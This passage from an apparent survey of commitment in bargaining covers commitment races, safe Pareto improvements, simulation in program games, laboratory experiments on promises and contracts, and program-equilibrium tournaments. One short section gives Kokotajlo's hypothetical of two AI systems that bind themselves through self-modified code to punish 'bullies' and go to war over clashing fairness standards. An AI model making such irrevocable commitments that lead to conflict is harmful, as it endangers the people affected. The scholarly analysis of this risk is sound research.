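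The argument breaks down if commitments never fail, because a player who tries to commit against someone certain to have committed pays the cost and gains nothing. Three outcomes then remain. One player takes everything in two of them, and conflict is very likely in the third. If an attempt costs 0.1, for example, each player in the third outcome commits with probability 0.98.

The timing of commitments also matters. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the 2008 result assumes players can attempt to commit only before negotiations start. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) lets players commit during the negotiations too, and has commitments lapse at random. The players begin with incompatible commitments and wait until one lapses, so the conflict delays agreement instead of preventing it. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual agreement.

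Bargainers can avoid conflict even when backing down carries a heavy penalty. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the penalty depends on what the players have demanded, and bargainers who know each other well agree immediately. In larger groups, the voting rule can matter. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any offer below some threshold. There is always an inefficient equilibrium if agreement must be unanimous, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. A majority can leave out someone who demands too much, which makes tough demands less attractive.

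### Commitment races

In these models, the rules fix when players can commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that players who can choose when to commit will often do so too early. His argument concerns players who decide entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such a player gives way on learning that the other has committed to 7, so each wants to commit first.

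Who commits "first" depends on what each player knows about the other when committing, not on clock time. Two players who commit years apart, each knowing nothing of the other, are in the same position as two drivers in Chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Learning about the other player helps a player choose a sensible commitment, but it also exposes them to pressure from commitments the other has already made.

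Commitments can lead to conflict even when the players are not greedy. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish bullies but use different standards of fairness, and they go to war when they meet. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained.

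The two standards can clash when, for example, Row and Column have 10 units of water to divide and Column can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Row 6.25 of a possible 10 and Column 3.75 of a possible 6. If Row has committed to fight unless she gets 6.25, and Column has committed to fight unless he gets 5, they will fight even though each is asking only for what seems fair.

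An obvious objection is that intelligent players would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that players have an incentive to commit before they have finished thinking. They would do better collectively if they all waited and learned more, but each gains by committing sooner. Another objection is that people seldom get into such fights. He answers that people are bad at binding themselves, while a program might do it by altering its own code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have been much worse if she could have made that commitment binding.

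This argument is informal and includes no estimate of how often races would occur, and Kokotajlo says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

### Whether careful reasoners would race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, expects sufficiently capable reasoners to avoid commitment races. He thinks that learning something should not harm a rational agent unless someone else deliberately punishes her for knowing it, and that a sensible policy would make such punishment unprofitable.

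Row can apply this idea to the division of 10. If she always takes 3 when Column has committed to 7, she gives him a reason to commit. Suppose she instead accepts 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise refuses to deal. Demanding 7 now gets Column 4.9 on average, so he does better to split the money equally and get 5. If he makes the demand anyway, they still reach an agreement seven times in ten.

The same policy reduces the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. In the water example, Column could accept Row's demand for 6.25 with a probability slightly below 0.8. Row would then average slightly less than the 5 that Column considers fair, and they would fail to agree only about one time in five.

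However, Row's policy can deter Column only if he learns of it before he commits. If he has already committed to 7 without knowing about it, Row loses 3 by refusing him and deters nobody, unless future partners are watching. Row's policy is also a commitment, so players could race to establish policies just as they could race to make demands.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a web post from April 2025, proposed that a player could resist pressure by not simulating the other until after committing. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He now claims only that, if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, his solution would stop the overlap from escalating into disaster. Refusing to simulate the other player prevents bullying, but then both players commit without knowing what the other will do, which is how incompatible commitments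 arise.

### Commitments that can be revised

Another way to reduce the danger is to make commitments that allow for things one has not yet thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, develops this idea for agents who follow updateless decision theory, and so stick to the policy that looked best at the outset.

In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a driver who moves first and predicts her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to always dare, he predicts this and swerves. But some drivers are "crazy" and dare regardless of her policy. If the probability of meeting one is *p*, always daring is worth −10*p* to Alice on average, while swerving whenever the driver dares is worth −1. Always daring is therefore the better policy only if *p* is less than one tenth.

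Suppose Alice has never considered that the other driver might be crazy. She adopts the policy of always daring, and then sees the other driver dare. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. She swerves if her answer is one half.

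Alice is still updateless, because she does not treat the driver's daring as evidence that he is crazy. If she decides that *p* should have been one twentieth, she continues to dare and crashes.

An ordinary driver can also exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that daring will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he will dare, and she will get −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her policy whenever revision would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash into any driver who really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be both optimal by the revised probabilities and immune to such exploitation, and they prefer the first property.

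A commenter on *open minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. A co-author replied that Alice gives up no expected value by the probabilities she now thinks she should have started with. Both can be right, because a revocable commitment deters an ordinary driver less, but Alice may reasonably accept that if crazy drivers are common enough.

### Safe Pareto improvements

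Players can also leave their disagreement unresolved but make its consequences less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who hand a game to delegates whose judgement they trust but whose play they cannot predict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the delegates would have played.

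In the main example, two countries want the oil-rich desert between them. Each country's delegate decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert.

| Demand Game | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
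| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so both delegates raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. If both delegates demand the desert, there is a war and each country gets −3.

The countries can improve on this by jointly telling their delegates not to raise armies, and by rewarding them as if two demands still led to war. The delegates then face these payoffs:

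| Delegates' payoffs | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|
| No army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The delegates' payoffs are the same as in the game with armies, so they should make the same demands as before. But if both demand the desert, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Their payoffs from every other outcome are unchanged. If each delegate demands the desert with probability one quarter, as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

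The countries could agree to refrain, which would give each a payoff of 1. But a country that expects its delegate to win the desert and get 2 would reject that agreement, and a country that doesn't expect this might pretend to. The altered game avoids this dispute because it benefits both countries whatever they expect.

The argument relies on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated act, and that removing such acts does not affect how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the acts and the scale of the payoffs. Schelling's work on focal points is a reason to doubt the second, since people often use names and context to coordinate. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the description of the game should include any context that matters. The delegates must also be unable to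 make further commitments of their own.

Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise the other could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5. A suitable instruction is to play the altered game if the other country's instruction is analogous, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can reach any safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium, provided the original game would have given each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

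### Extending and choosing safe improvements

Safe Pareto improvements of this original kind are uncommon. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated random two-player games with three to nine acts per player and found such an improvement in only 6.4 per cent of them. The share rose to 46.3 per cent when players could use "token games" with payments. In a token game, the players first commit to act and pay each other according to the result of the game, then reveal moves that mean nothing in themselves. Real disputes may not resemble games with random payoffs, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

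They also describe a scheme with an outside bettor, which we can apply to the division of 10. Row and Column each write down "7" or "flexible" and commit to always giving out the full 10. If the notes are compatible, they divide it as in the original game. If both wrote "7", the bettor gets the whole 10. The players therefore face the same payoffs from the division as before, but none of the 10 is wasted. If the bettor thinks he has a 16 per cent chance of receiving the 10, he will pay up to 1.6 in advance for that chance. If he pays the full 1.6 and the players split it equally, each player's average rises from 4.2 to 5.

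The scheme works only if selling this right does not change how the players behave. They must not have committed to their demands beforehand, the bettor must have no influence over them, and they must not be able to learn anything about each other from the price. Given such a bettor, the scheme helps in almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary.

A game may have several safe improvements that favour different players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make it harder to choose between them. Players who commit to rival improvements could end up back in the original conflict.

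DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, partly solve this problem for players who submit programs and have beliefs about what the others will submit. Their programs can "renegotiate" by replacing an inefficient default outcome with one that is better for both players. Under fairly mild conditions on their beliefs, players always prefer programs that can do this. They should also be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where each gets the lowest payoff they could have in any efficient outcome. In the division of 10 that payoff is 3, so two such players who both demand 7 would get at least 3 each, but renegotiation does not guarantee them more.

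Making a clash less harmful risks encouraging tougher demands. If both players chose their demands knowing that a clash would give them 3 each, demanding 7 would never be worse than staying flexible. They might then both demand 7 and get 3 each, less than the 4.2 they averaged when a clash gave them nothing. Renegotiation is safe only if it leaves the original demands unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer ensure this in the desert example by continuing to penalise the delegates as if there had been a war.

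### When simulation lowers welfare

Programs that renegotiate have to learn something about each other, but being able to predict another player is not always an advantage. In the division of 10, suppose Row can simulate Column before she chooses, and Column knows this. He will commit to 7 because he is confident that she will find out and take 3.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analysed games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. If a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation can make both players better off. In other games, it makes both worse off.

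For example, suppose Column can stay at home or carry goods through one of two mountain passes, and Row can place a toll collector at one of them. If Row picks the pass Column uses, she gets 3 and he loses 2. If she picks the other, she gets nothing and he gets 4. If he stays at home, both get 0. Without simulation, each chooses a pass at random, and on average Row gets 1.5 and Column gets 1.

If Row can simulate Column's choice without lowering her payoff, she always catches him, so he stays at home and both get nothing. If each simulation lowers her payoff by 0.15, there is an equilibrium in which he travels one time in ten and she simulates him one time in three. She then averages 0.15 and he averages 0. Both would be better off if Row could provably give up the ability to simulate him. Column could also solve the problem by choosing his pass with a coin toss that her simulation could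 not reproduce.

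## Laboratory experiments with people

Many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once in the laboratory, although players who care only about their own payoffs should not. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had each participant play the game once, in one of four versions that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. As that payoff rose, cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent. An experiment on commitment therefore needs a control group that plays for the same payoffs without the commitment.

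### Predicting what a stranger will do

Frank's argument that guilt can benefit the people who feel it depends on others recognising who is prone to it. In 1993, he tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with this report's usual payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0. Each participant predicted what the other two would do. The predictions were more accurate than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative during the conversation.

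*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined this experiment with replications by Brosig (2002) and Reed and colleagues (2012) and with three new studies. It measured the accuracy of people's predictions with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a person predicts cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions contain no information about the partner's choice.

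| Study | Participants | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | Groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | Groups of 3, 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | Groups of 2 or 3, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
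| All six studies combined | 702 | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

People can therefore predict a stranger's choice, but not very well, and the results vary a lot between studies. The one study that found no such ability had the largest groups, so its participants may have learned less about each partner.

An odds ratio of 2.19 is too low for Gauthier's argument to work with these payoffs. Even in the most favourable population, the argument requires people to trust cooperators more than twice as often as defectors. If people trust 80 per cent of cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they also trust about 65 per cent of defectors, so they trust cooperators only 1.2 times as often. They would need an odds ratio of 6 to trust cooperators twice as often. People who trusted almost nobody could meet the condition with a lower odds ratio, but they would rarely cooperate. Frank's argument has the same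 difficulty, because guilt survives in the simple model above only if people recognise more than half of the guiltless, and here they recognise 35 per cent.

The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Sparks and colleagues left out participants who announced that they would defect, and whose partners always believed them. People may also judge their friends better than strangers, but the evidence is limited. The few participants in Brosig's experiment who already knew each other predicted perfectly, while acquainted participants in the first of the new studies were right 70 per cent of the time, less than the 74.5 per cent they would have achieved by guessing.

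These experiments also measure something slightly different from what Frank and Gauthier need. If two people agree to cooperate and then do, they will have predicted each other correctly even if neither has learned anything about the other's character. In that case, the conversation changed what they did, and their predictions were accurate because they knew what they had agreed. An experiment would have to vary the conversation to distinguish this explanation from an ability to judge character.

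### Promises without enforcement

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises that nobody could enforce. Player A first decides whether to form a partnership with player B. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A enters, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A gets $12, unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. A selfish B never rolls, so A should stay out, although each would get $10 on average if A entered and B rolled.

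The die also means that a player A who gets nothing cannot tell whether B refused to roll or rolled a one, so B has little reason to fear being found out.

The experiment had 15 sessions of 24 to 36 participants each at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In some treatments, B could write A a message before A chose, and in others neither could write. In one treatment, A could write to B instead. Two treatments raised the payoff from staying out to $7, to test whether messages still helped when A had less to gain from a partnership. Messages in which B promised to roll greatly increased cooperation.

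Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting down other people's expectations. Suppose B thinks that A puts the probability of a roll at *τ*. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, so B believes that A expects to receive 10*τ*. If B takes the $14, he feels guilt worth *γ* for each dollar of disappointed expectation, and rolls if

14 − 10*γτ* < 10, or *γτ* > 0.4

If *γ* is 0.5, B rolls only if he thinks A is more than 80 per cent confident that he will. So if making a promise raised his estimate of her confidence from 60 to 90 per cent, he would keep the promise.

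To test this, the researchers asked each B to guess how likely the As thought a roll was, and paid $5 for a good guess. The Bs who gave higher guesses were more likely to roll, as the theory predicts. But this correlation could also arise if Bs who had already decided to roll, for whatever reason, assumed that other people expected it.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of promises from that of expectations by switching partners. In each of eight rounds, 192 students in Jena exchanged messages in pairs, and the computer then picked one member of each pair to choose between keeping €14 and rolling a die. In their messages, 79 per cent of the students had promised to roll if they were picked. In half the pairs, the computer also gave the chooser a new recipient from another pair. Choosers knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier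 conversation, and nearly all did. Recipients did not know about it, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to expect a roll whether or not their partner had been switched.

| Share who rolled | Same partner | New partner who had received a promise | New partner who had received none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser had promised to roll | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Chooser had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

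Choosers who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54 per cent of the time for someone who had heard the same promise from another person. They believed both recipients had about equally high expectations. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own promises, and that a wish to meet expectations cannot explain the difference.

The results in the table also suggest that promises change behaviour rather than reveal a disposition. If promises revealed who was generous, the people who made them should also have rolled more often for new partners, but they did not. Choosers who had made no promise rolled for about half of their partners whether or not the computer had switched them, so conversation alone did not make choosers kinder to the person they had talked to. Few people made no promise, which makes this second comparison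 less precise. A promise therefore seems to give its maker a new preference, which applies only to the person who received it.

The preference is not very strong, as 27 per cent of the promisers who kept their partners still took the money. It also seems to depend on how people make the promise. In a later experiment, reported in *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), participants could send a ready-made promise or nothing, instead of writing their own message, and the promises worked much less well. Writing a promise in one's own words may make it feel more binding or sound more sincere.

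### Promises compared with contracts

*Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation* (Casari and Cason, 2012) compares promises with contracts. In the experiment, two partners must both work hard to produce a surplus, and one of them then decides how to divide it. The other partner has reason to work only if he expects a fair share.

Compared with when the stronger partner could promise the other nothing, both worked hard twice as often when she could promise a non-binding bonus, and more than three times as often when they had an enforceable contract. When promises were unenforceable, the stronger partners most often offered an equal split, but delivered one only about a quarter of the time. Over the rounds, joint effort rose when partners had contracts and fell when they had only promises or neither.

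This is a harder test of promises than Vanberg's, because participants could learn from earlier rounds how often people kept their promises. It suggests that even if many people feel bound by a promise, those who don't can gradually reduce everyone else's trust.

### Promised payments in the prisoner's dilemma

In theory, selfish players who use Varian's compensation mechanism should promise each other just enough payment to make cooperating worthwhile, and then both cooperate. *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) reports the first test. In its game, Row earns 3 more by defecting than by cooperating, and Column earns 4 more, whatever the other player does. Promising Row 3 and Column 4 for cooperating therefore makes each indifferent, and raising each promise by one unit makes cooperation the dominant strategy for both. Cooperation rose from 26 per cent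 without promises to 50 per cent with them.

In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) used three games in which promises leave players with more to work out.

| Without promises | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 40, 52 | 8, 60 |
| Row defects | 52, 8 | 28, 24 |

| Row promises 12, Column promises 16 | Column cooperates | Column defects |
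|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| Row defects | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

After these promises, Row does best to cooperate if Column cooperates (a payoff of 44 rather than 40) and to defect if Column defects (28 rather than 24). The same is true for Column. The promises have turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so players who have promised the right amounts must still trust each other to cooperate.

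The experiment had nine sessions of 16 students, each lasting 25 rounds with changing partners. In three sessions, players could not make promises.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | Without promises | With promises |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian | 26% | 50% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 1 | 16% | 54% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 2 | 18% | 68% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 3 | 11% | 43% |

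Promised payments had a large effect on cooperation in every game, but it remained far below 100 per cent, partly because people often promised too little. In about a third of cases in the three newer games, the promises did not make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and players cooperated least in those cases.

The other reason is equilibrium selection. Even after promises that should in theory lead to cooperation, both players cooperated only 54 per cent of the time in the first game, 60 per cent in the second and 29 per cent in the third. Players had less to gain in the third game, where mutual cooperation increased their total payoff by a third, compared with more than three quarters in the other two. In theory, mutual defection is also possible after some of the promises in that game.

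The details of the promises affected which equilibrium people reached. When a promise was just large enough to make its recipient indifferent between cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against one, cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points lower than when both promises exceeded that minimum. Charness and colleagues compare a minimal promise to an offer of nothing in a bargaining game, because the recipient can punish a stingy partner by rejecting either one, without losing anything.

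Players also cooperated more when their promises were equal. In the first game, both cooperated after 77 per cent of suitable equal promises, compared with 52 per cent when the promises narrowed the gap between their payoffs and 40 per cent when they widened it. A preference for equal payoffs cannot fully explain this, because equal promises cancel out and leave the original gap unchanged. Equal promises may also act like a focal point, an obvious pair to settle on, or seem fair in themselves.

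The researchers recruited students who had high grades or studied mathematics or science, hoping these students would find the promises they should make according to theory. Without promises, the students cooperated about as often as participants in other experiments, but people with less training might be worse at working out what to promise.

### Refunds, bonuses and pledges that depend on others

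Assurance contracts face the same problem of equilibrium selection. In 1991, Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee let members of small groups contribute any amount towards a threshold, and refunded them if the group fell short. Groups of five usually raised enough, which supports Bagnoli and Lipman's prediction that such groups can pay for a project without compulsion. But the members knew much about each other's budgets and how much each of them valued the project, which real fundraisers can rarely arrange.

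Cason and Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in an experiment published in 2017. As theory predicts, groups reached the threshold more often when contributors to a failed project received a bonus as well as their money back.

In real campaigns, people can also wait to see what others give, and a campaign that starts slowly may never recover. In 2021, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested a refund bonus reserved for early contributors. Refund bonuses raised the success rate by half or more, and restricting them to early contributors worked about as well as offering them to everyone and cost less. The researchers found that bonuses could pay for themselves, even after counting the payouts from failed campaigns.

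Whether they do so elsewhere depends on the organiser's income from a successful campaign. Suppose bonuses raise the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent. In a hundred campaigns, the organiser then collects 20 more fees and pays bonuses in the 40 that still fail. She gains only if the bonuses for a failed campaign total less than half the fee for a successful one.

Experiments have also tested conditional commitments. Reischmann and Oechssler reported in 2018 that groups using their conditional contribution mechanism contributed more than groups making ordinary voluntary contributions.

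Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels studied negotiations in 2021, with climate agreements in mind. Their participants had different costs and benefits from contributing to a public good. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, some negotiated a single commitment that applied equally to everyone, and others tried to tailor a common agreement to each member's circumstances. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation, whether or not the experimenter enforced the agreement, and enforcement increased cooperation most under it. People have less reason to hold back when they negotiate a uniform commitment, because a higher one applies to everyone, while a person who raises only their own commitment pays for the increase alone.

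### An option to wait

People can sometimes coordinate without promising or paying anything. In *Coordination via delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) studied a four-player assurance game in which each player chooses a safe or a risky act. The safe act always pays 45. The risky act pays 55 if all four choose it and 5 otherwise. A player should therefore take the risk only if she thinks there is more than an 80 per cent chance that all three others will. If the others choose independently, each must be about 93 per cent likely to take it.

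In the version with delay, players can either take the safe act immediately, which is final, or wait. Those who wait learn whether anyone has taken the safe act, and then choose between the safe and risky acts. Nobody can commit to the risky act in the first period, but waiting can still reveal an intention to take it. A player who intends to take the safe act whatever happens gains nothing by waiting, and might mislead someone else into taking the risk. If she cares even slightly about the others, she will therefore take the safe act immediately. The others can then infer that anyone who waits intends to take the risk if everybody else waits too.

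This reasoning leads only to the outcome where all four wait and then take the risk. Ordinary equilibrium analysis also allows the outcome where all four wait and then play safe, so the experiment tests whether people can follow the longer reasoning.

The main comparison involved 42 groups of four students in Shanghai, and each group stayed together for 15 rounds. Groups reached the efficient outcome 14 per cent of the time without the option to wait and more than 60 per cent of the time with it. Average payoffs rose from 42.4 to 49.6 a round. The groups that could not wait would have done better if all their members had always chosen the safe action and received 45.

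Most participants followed the strategy that the argument supports. The effect was similar when Jin and colleagues changed the wording of the message "nobody chose the safe act" and offered a provisional risky choice in the first period, and when they told players how many people had played safe. These results count against the objection that the message nudged participants towards the risky act. In a separate task, over 90 per cent of participants in the sessions with changing groups showed at least the slight concern for others that the theory assumes.

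The benefit was smaller when groups changed every round. Groups reached the efficient outcome 0.6 per cent of the time without the option to wait, and about 17 percentage points more often with it. But average payoffs did not rise significantly and stayed below 45 in both treatments. When groups with the option to wait failed to coordinate, more of their members had taken the risk and received only 5 than in groups without it. A signal that most people understand can therefore still harm those who rely on it if one member does not act on it.

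### Stakes, enforcement and time

All these experiments involved small sums. In the California studies of promises and promised payments, participants earned about $15 or $16 for an hour, and a player could gain $4 by breaking a promise to roll. In the fixed groups in Shanghai, each person earned about 11 US cents more per round when the group moved from the safe outcome to the efficient one.

Theories of why people keep promises differ on whether the size of the stakes matters. In Charness and Dufwenberg's formula, guilt grows in proportion to the money at stake, so multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves the choice unchanged. If breaking one's word instead causes a fixed amount of discomfort, a large enough gain will outweigh it. Someone who would give up $50 to avoid that discomfort will keep a promise when breaking it would gain them $4, but not when it would gain them $4,000. An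 experiment with a single temptation of $4 cannot distinguish between the two theories, so its rate of promise-keeping may not apply to larger agreements.

The experiments on contracts also had unusually good enforcement. The experimenter saw every choice and transferred every promised payment, free of charge and without error. Neither player could dispute what had happened, hide a defection or pay the experimenter to release them. The results therefore show how people use a contract they can rely on, including how often they offer too little or fail to coordinate, but not whether people could obtain such a contract or what they would pay for one.

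Participants usually had about an hour to play, which is long enough to learn the rules but not to build lasting institutions or reputations. Results can change even in that time. Casari and Cason found that with experience, cooperation fell under promises and rose under contracts. By contrast, the effect of promised payments in the three prisoner's dilemmas changed little over 25 rounds. Outside the laboratory, people may have years to find loopholes in an agreement and to repair it.

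Anonymity is also hard to guarantee. Sparks and colleagues point out that students who talk face to face may expect to meet again on the same campus, whatever the experimenter tells them. Some of the cooperation in those studies may therefore come from concern for reputation. Vanberg's participants communicated by computer and never had the same partner twice, so reputation is less likely to explain why they kept their promises.

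## Tournaments, simulations and experiments with language models

The participants in these experiments could tell each other what they intended to do, but not show how they would decide. Programs can show this by revealing their source code, and the theorems on program games prove that suitably written programs can then cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once. The theorems do not show that people would write such programs, or that a program could analyze code written by a stranger. An online tournament tested both in 2013.

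### Tournaments between programs

Alex Mennen ran the tournament on LessWrong, an internet forum. Each entrant wrote a function in the programming language Scheme. The function received another entrant's source code and had ten seconds to return "cooperate" or "defect". Every program played every other program once. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so nobody had a reason to crash or to make an opponent crash. Each person could submit only one program and could not copy anyone else's code, which prevented a group from agreeing to submit the same CliqueBot.

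According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, 21 programs took part, and the three highest scorers all ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. A commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Entrant | What the program did | Tournament score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, usually defecting | 39 (1st) | 34.95 (3rd) |
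| rpglover64 | Chose at random | 38 (2nd) | 32.03 (7th) |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random | 36 (3rd) | 32.48 (6th) |
| selbram | Always defected | 34 (joint 4th) | 36.15 (2nd) |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 (joint 18th) | 26.12 (16th) |

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, cites the success of the random programs as a sign of how badly the others analysed code. The top three programs in the original results did ignore their opponents' code, but luck helped them. Three entries that cooperated with everyone scored 24, 26 and 28, a wider spread than the two points between third and fourth place. Over the reruns, these three entries' averages were within 0.1 of each other, and Quinn's program, which had originally tied for seventh, came first with 37.08.

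The reruns support Glass's low opinion of how well the entries read their opponents' code. A program that always defected came second and averaged ten points more than CooperateBot. If most entries had recognised a defector and defected in return, that program could have exploited only the few unconditional cooperators.

Entrants gave several explanations in the comments. One had written a program that crashed whenever it simulated another program containing a common Scheme command. Others had prepared for sophisticated opponents and neglected simple ones. Random programs are also hard to simulate, because a single run may not match what the program does in the real game. But several commenters expected random entries to do badly in a rematch, because a program can easily check for random choices and defect when it finds them.

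In 2014, tetronian2 announced a successor in another language, Haskell. Programs could run each other but could not see each other's code, and the penalty for running out of time was smaller. There were eleven entries. Each pair played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, so a program could also reward and punish its opponent's earlier moves, which makes any cooperation weaker evidence about transparency. Simulation also gave programs a new reason to defect near the end of a match. One entrant meant their program to defect on the fourth-last turn if it foresaw that its opponent would defect on the third-last, but it did not work as planned. If every program successfully reasoned this way, cooperation would unravel backwards from the final turn.

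### Populations of programs

A program's score in a tournament depends on which other programs enter. Duclaux and colleagues examined which programs would spread if successful ones became more common. They used proofs to determine how each program treats every other, so bugs and time limits did not affect the results. Their main set has eight programs.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
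| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the other program would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects against programs that would cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with most others that would cooperate with someone |
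| DupocBot | Defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect |

EBot's "someone" is either CooperateBot or a program that mirrors whatever its opponent does. DBot is a strange rule because it cooperates with DefectBot and defects against a copy of itself. One entrant in the 2013 tournament submitted a program despite noticing that it had the same two faults.

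The next table shows the row program's payoff against each opponent. A program scores 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
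| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The asterisks mark two pairings whose outcomes depend on how short certain proofs can be, which is an unsolved problem. Duclaux and colleagues assume here that the proofs are too long for DupocBot to find.

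With these payoffs, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, everyone cooperates and gets 2. In the second, everyone defects and gets 0, because all the players use DefectBot or a mixture of DefectBot and OBot. The third has a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 games, and each gets 1.5 on average.

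DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and the table shows why. Suppose a cooperative population contains a share *a* of CooperateBots and a share *c* of TitForTatBots, and the rest are DupocBots. A DefectBot in this population earns 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from the others, so it gains no advantage only if

3*a* ≤ 2

An OBot earns 2 from each CooperateBot and 3 from each TitForTatBot, so the population must also satisfy

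2*a* + 3*c* ≤ 2

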